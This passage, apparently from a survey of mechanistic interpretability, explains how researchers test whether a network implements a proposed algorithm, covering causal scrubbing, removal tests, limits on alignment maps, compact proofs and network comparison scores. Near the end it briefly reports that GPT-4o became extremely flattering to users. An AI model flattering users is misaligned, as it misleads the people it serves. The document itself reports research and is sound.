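Another approach is to try new kinds of input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites an experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues on tasks like the price check, where a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether the language model would handle such variants correctly. Roughly, the model succeeded when it processed the new input with an algorithm it already used. But a failure on new inputs is ambiguous, because the network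 may use a different method there. A success can also mislead, since parasite features worked on new words too.

### Removing a part to see whether the network needs it

In a removal test, a researcher disables the part that supposedly holds a variable and checks whether performance drops. This can expose a match that works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. But a part the network does use will look unnecessary if other parts take over, as GPT-2's backup heads did. An irrelevant part can also look necessary if removing it disrupts later layers.

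The second risk depends on what replaces the missing activations. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against using zeros or averages, because later layers may never receive such values in normal operation. It recommends resampling, which means using the activations from a randomly chosen input. These values are realistic but carry no information about the current input.

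Any such test relies on assumptions about the rest of the network, for example that the intervention doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state these assumptions.

### Limiting the alignment map

With an unrestricted alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under the conditions of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Researchers therefore have to limit what the map may do. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the choice with two programs that decide whether two pairs of objects match:

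- Program 1 checks whether the first pair is equal, checks whether the second pair is equal, and compares the results.
- Program 2 checks whether the first pair is equal. Separately, it works out the whole answer in a single step and outputs it.

Program 2 never stores whether the second pair is equal. But that value can be recovered from the two values it does store, because the second pair is equal exactly when the first result and the answer are the same.

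| First pair equal (stored) | Answer (stored) | Are the stored values the same? | Second pair equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

A map that is allowed to combine the stored values can therefore make Program 2 look like Program 1, but the interventions become odd. To imitate overwriting the first result in Program 1, a researcher has to change both the value Program 2 stores and how it computes its answer. Requiring the map to leave the stored values as they are would distinguish the two programs.

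In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps, although networks may not store every variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly. The direction of their activations encodes each symbol, and the size encodes its position.

Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar argument about probes. A complex probe can learn the answer by itself, so researchers tried comparing its results with its results on a control task, weighing its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how much information it takes to describe it. None of these methods settled how complex a probe should be.

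### Preferring the simplest candidate

Geiger and colleagues note two good reasons to prefer simple candidates. Networks tend to learn in ways that favour compact solutions, and a simple rule may predict new behaviour better than one that fits the known behaviour exactly. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of objects as equal. A candidate with a special rule for that pair would match the network perfectly, while a simpler candidate would mispredict the network's answer for that pair. The simpler one could still be the better explanation, especially if further training corrects the network's mistake.

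In the enumeration study, however, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity (using as few components as possible) singled out one explanation. One reason is that many explanations tie on these measures, since the same formula can fit in several places and some interpretations of a circuit only swap the roles of two neurons. Other explanations differ in size by a single gate, and the researchers doubt that one extra component is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

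The count also depends on which operations are available. "X implies Y" is one gate in their readings, but it takes two in a language with only AND, OR and NOT, where it becomes "not X, or Y". The simplest program for a task also may not be the one that training finds. For example, few people would have guessed that a network adds numbers using waves.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing turns resampling into a test of a whole hypothesis. Interchange interventions mostly use swaps that should change the output in a predicted way. In causal scrubbing, a computer makes as many swaps as possible that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right:

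1. The researcher writes the candidate as a graph and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable.
2. The program picks an input and works backwards from the output.
3. Where a part holds a variable, the program takes that part's activations from a random input on which the variable has the same value.
4. Where the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, the program takes its activations from any random input.
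5. The program does the same for everything that feeds into each variable, back to the input, and then measures how well the network still performs.

Adding three numbers shows how this can expose a wrong candidate. Suppose the hypothesis is AB-first and the input is (1,2,3), so the stored sum should be 3. The program may replace it with the value from (2,1,9), since 2 + 1 is also 3. A network that runs AB-first still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. But if the network runs BC-first, that location holds b+c, so the swap brings in 1 + 9 = 10 and the network outputs 1 + 10 = 11.

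Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. The hypothesis had three parts:

- **Claim 1:** Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero.
- **Claim 2:** The first two heads depend only on the first position, which holds the first bracket and the overall share of opening brackets.
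- **Claim 3:** The third head depends on whether the depth is negative at each position, counting from right to left.

The table shows how much of the network's performance remained, on a scale where 100 percent is the original network's loss and 0 percent is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

| Claims tested | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
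| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step allows none and gets a perfect score. A score of 72 percent for a detailed account can therefore be more informative than 93 percent for a vague one.

The method also showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete for a two-layer language model. In that account, an induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. On web text where induction was likely to help, the account preserved only 35 percent of performance. Revising it so that the head could compare three consecutive tokens, along with some other changes, raised the figure to 86 percent.

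A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score better by leaving something out. For example, a network might have one circuit that follows a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only does harm, so ignoring it makes the rest of the hypothesis look better than it is. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add the details that change the hypothesis's score most.

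The method is awkward to use with continuous quantities because it swaps activations only between inputs on which a variable has exactly the same value. The data may also contain no second input with the required value.

### Axioms from program analysis

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both test a candidate by the network's final output. Palumbo and colleagues also compare the intermediate values directly. Their axioms are based on abstract interpretation, which analyses software by tracking a simplified version of its data, such as the sign of each number.

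To apply the axioms, a researcher divides the network and the candidate into the same number of steps and supplies two translations for each step. One turns activations into the candidate's variables, and the other turns variables back into activations. The candidate and the network then have to agree on all but a small share of inputs, ε, in four kinds of comparison:

| What the researcher compares | One step at a time | All steps so far |
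|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | Axiom 2 | Axiom 1 |
| The network's output after the candidate's values replace its own | Axiom 4 | Axiom 3 |

The last column matters because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to 10 percent. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original evidence for the Clock algorithm tested its steps separately but not in sequence. The checks are easy to run, since each error rate can be estimated from a sample of inputs without knowing the correct answers.

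The weak point is that the researcher has to choose the translations. The Clock account passed or failed depending on the criterion for counting two intermediate values as equal, so the axioms do not remove the problem of flexible maps. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Proofs that rely on the explanation

A different standard is what an explanation makes it possible to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so if the input is a 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about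 53 percent of the attention.

As in the proofs about networks that combine permutations, the explanation removes the need to test every input, here all 16.8 million. For example, the positions of the numbers hardly matter, and a mathematical property of these networks means that only inputs with at most three different numbers need checking. An even shorter proof treats attention as depending almost entirely on a number's size.

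The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. The network's actual accuracy is therefore never below the guaranteed figure, but a poor explanation gives a low guarantee.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
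| Use more of the explanation to combine cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder estimates of what is left out | 34.9% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of the proof. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention actually depended almost entirely on size. Researchers could therefore compare rival explanations by how good a guarantee each one supports in proofs of equal length.

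The main obstacle is noise from the parts an explanation leaves out. These parts may be small and mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. When the researchers simplified three weight matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee useless. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Larger networks have many more places where worst-case errors could build up.

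### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid the need for a candidate by asking only whether two networks run the same algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure approximates this by comparing activations:

1. For each network, identify the components that don't matter for the task, and change or disable some of them. The resulting variants should still run the same algorithm.
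2. Measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network. Then do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat this for n rounds and count the number of times, s, that a network is closer to its own variant.

The agreement score, which they call congruity, is

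1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 200 and the score is 0. If the two networks run the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so s is about 100 and the score is near 1.

They tested the procedure on their six hand-coded permutation detectors, four of which sort the list and two of which check for duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 networks with different architectures and weights but the same underlying algorithm. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate.

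Networks that shared a program scored high. Agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

Sun and Toneva then studied language models that identify indirect objects. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A researcher might therefore study Pythia-160M and apply the result to the much larger Pythia-2.8B. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and it is unclear why.

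They also compared two tasks within GPT-2. One was naming a word's part of speech from examples such as "tree: noun", and the other was ordinary next-token prediction. Agreement between the two tasks was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend largely on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

The procedure still requires a researcher to know which components are irrelevant, so an incomplete circuit could produce variants that run a different algorithm. It also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, but a researcher could in principle build a network for each candidate and check which one a trained network resembles.

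### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Some researchers don't think it matters if several explanations survive these tests. They argue that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend DAS. Potts (2025), who helped to develop DAS, takes a similarly practical view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, although he doesn't discuss uniqueness. He says that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

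By that standard, the record on safety is weak, and Potts knows of no clear success. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they didn't use any analysis of its internal mechanism.

The opposing view is that incompatible accounts can't all describe the mechanism. Two accounts can differ without being incompatible, for instance if one describes what a network computes and the other how the hardware does it. Méloux and colleagues therefore call explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or locations. Such accounts differ on which internal steps lead from the input to the output.

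Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one correct explanation to find. Networks that generalise have learned structure from their data, and the ideal explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation", describes the computations that use this structure. If they are right, a candidate can be wrong even when it predicts every output. But nobody has the ideal explanation to compare candidates with, so researchers have to rely on tests that several candidates pass.

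Philosophers of science call this kind of problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to choose between theories. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are built on different quantities but make identical predictions. In such cases, philosophers often appeal to explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or the ability to unify many facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use such virtues to evaluate interpretability methods in a companion paper. They value explanations that compress what we know, but only if the compression helps people understand it, which compressing a file into a zip does not.

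The theorem about alignment maps by Sutter and colleagues resembles an older philosophical argument. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, physical systems implement computations trivially. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even to definitions based on causes.

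They accept the result instead of looking for a stricter definition. If a map lets a researcher control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map. But they say that not every such claim is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than understand one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help.

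This reply ranks the candidates without requiring that only one be correct. It also weakens the case for accepting any explanation that works on the inputs tested so far, since two candidates that agree on those inputs may differ on others. The ranking can depend on the purpose, and Geiger and colleagues expect different kinds of systems and tasks to need different limits on the map. They argue that predicting how a network will change with further training also requires understanding how it learns.
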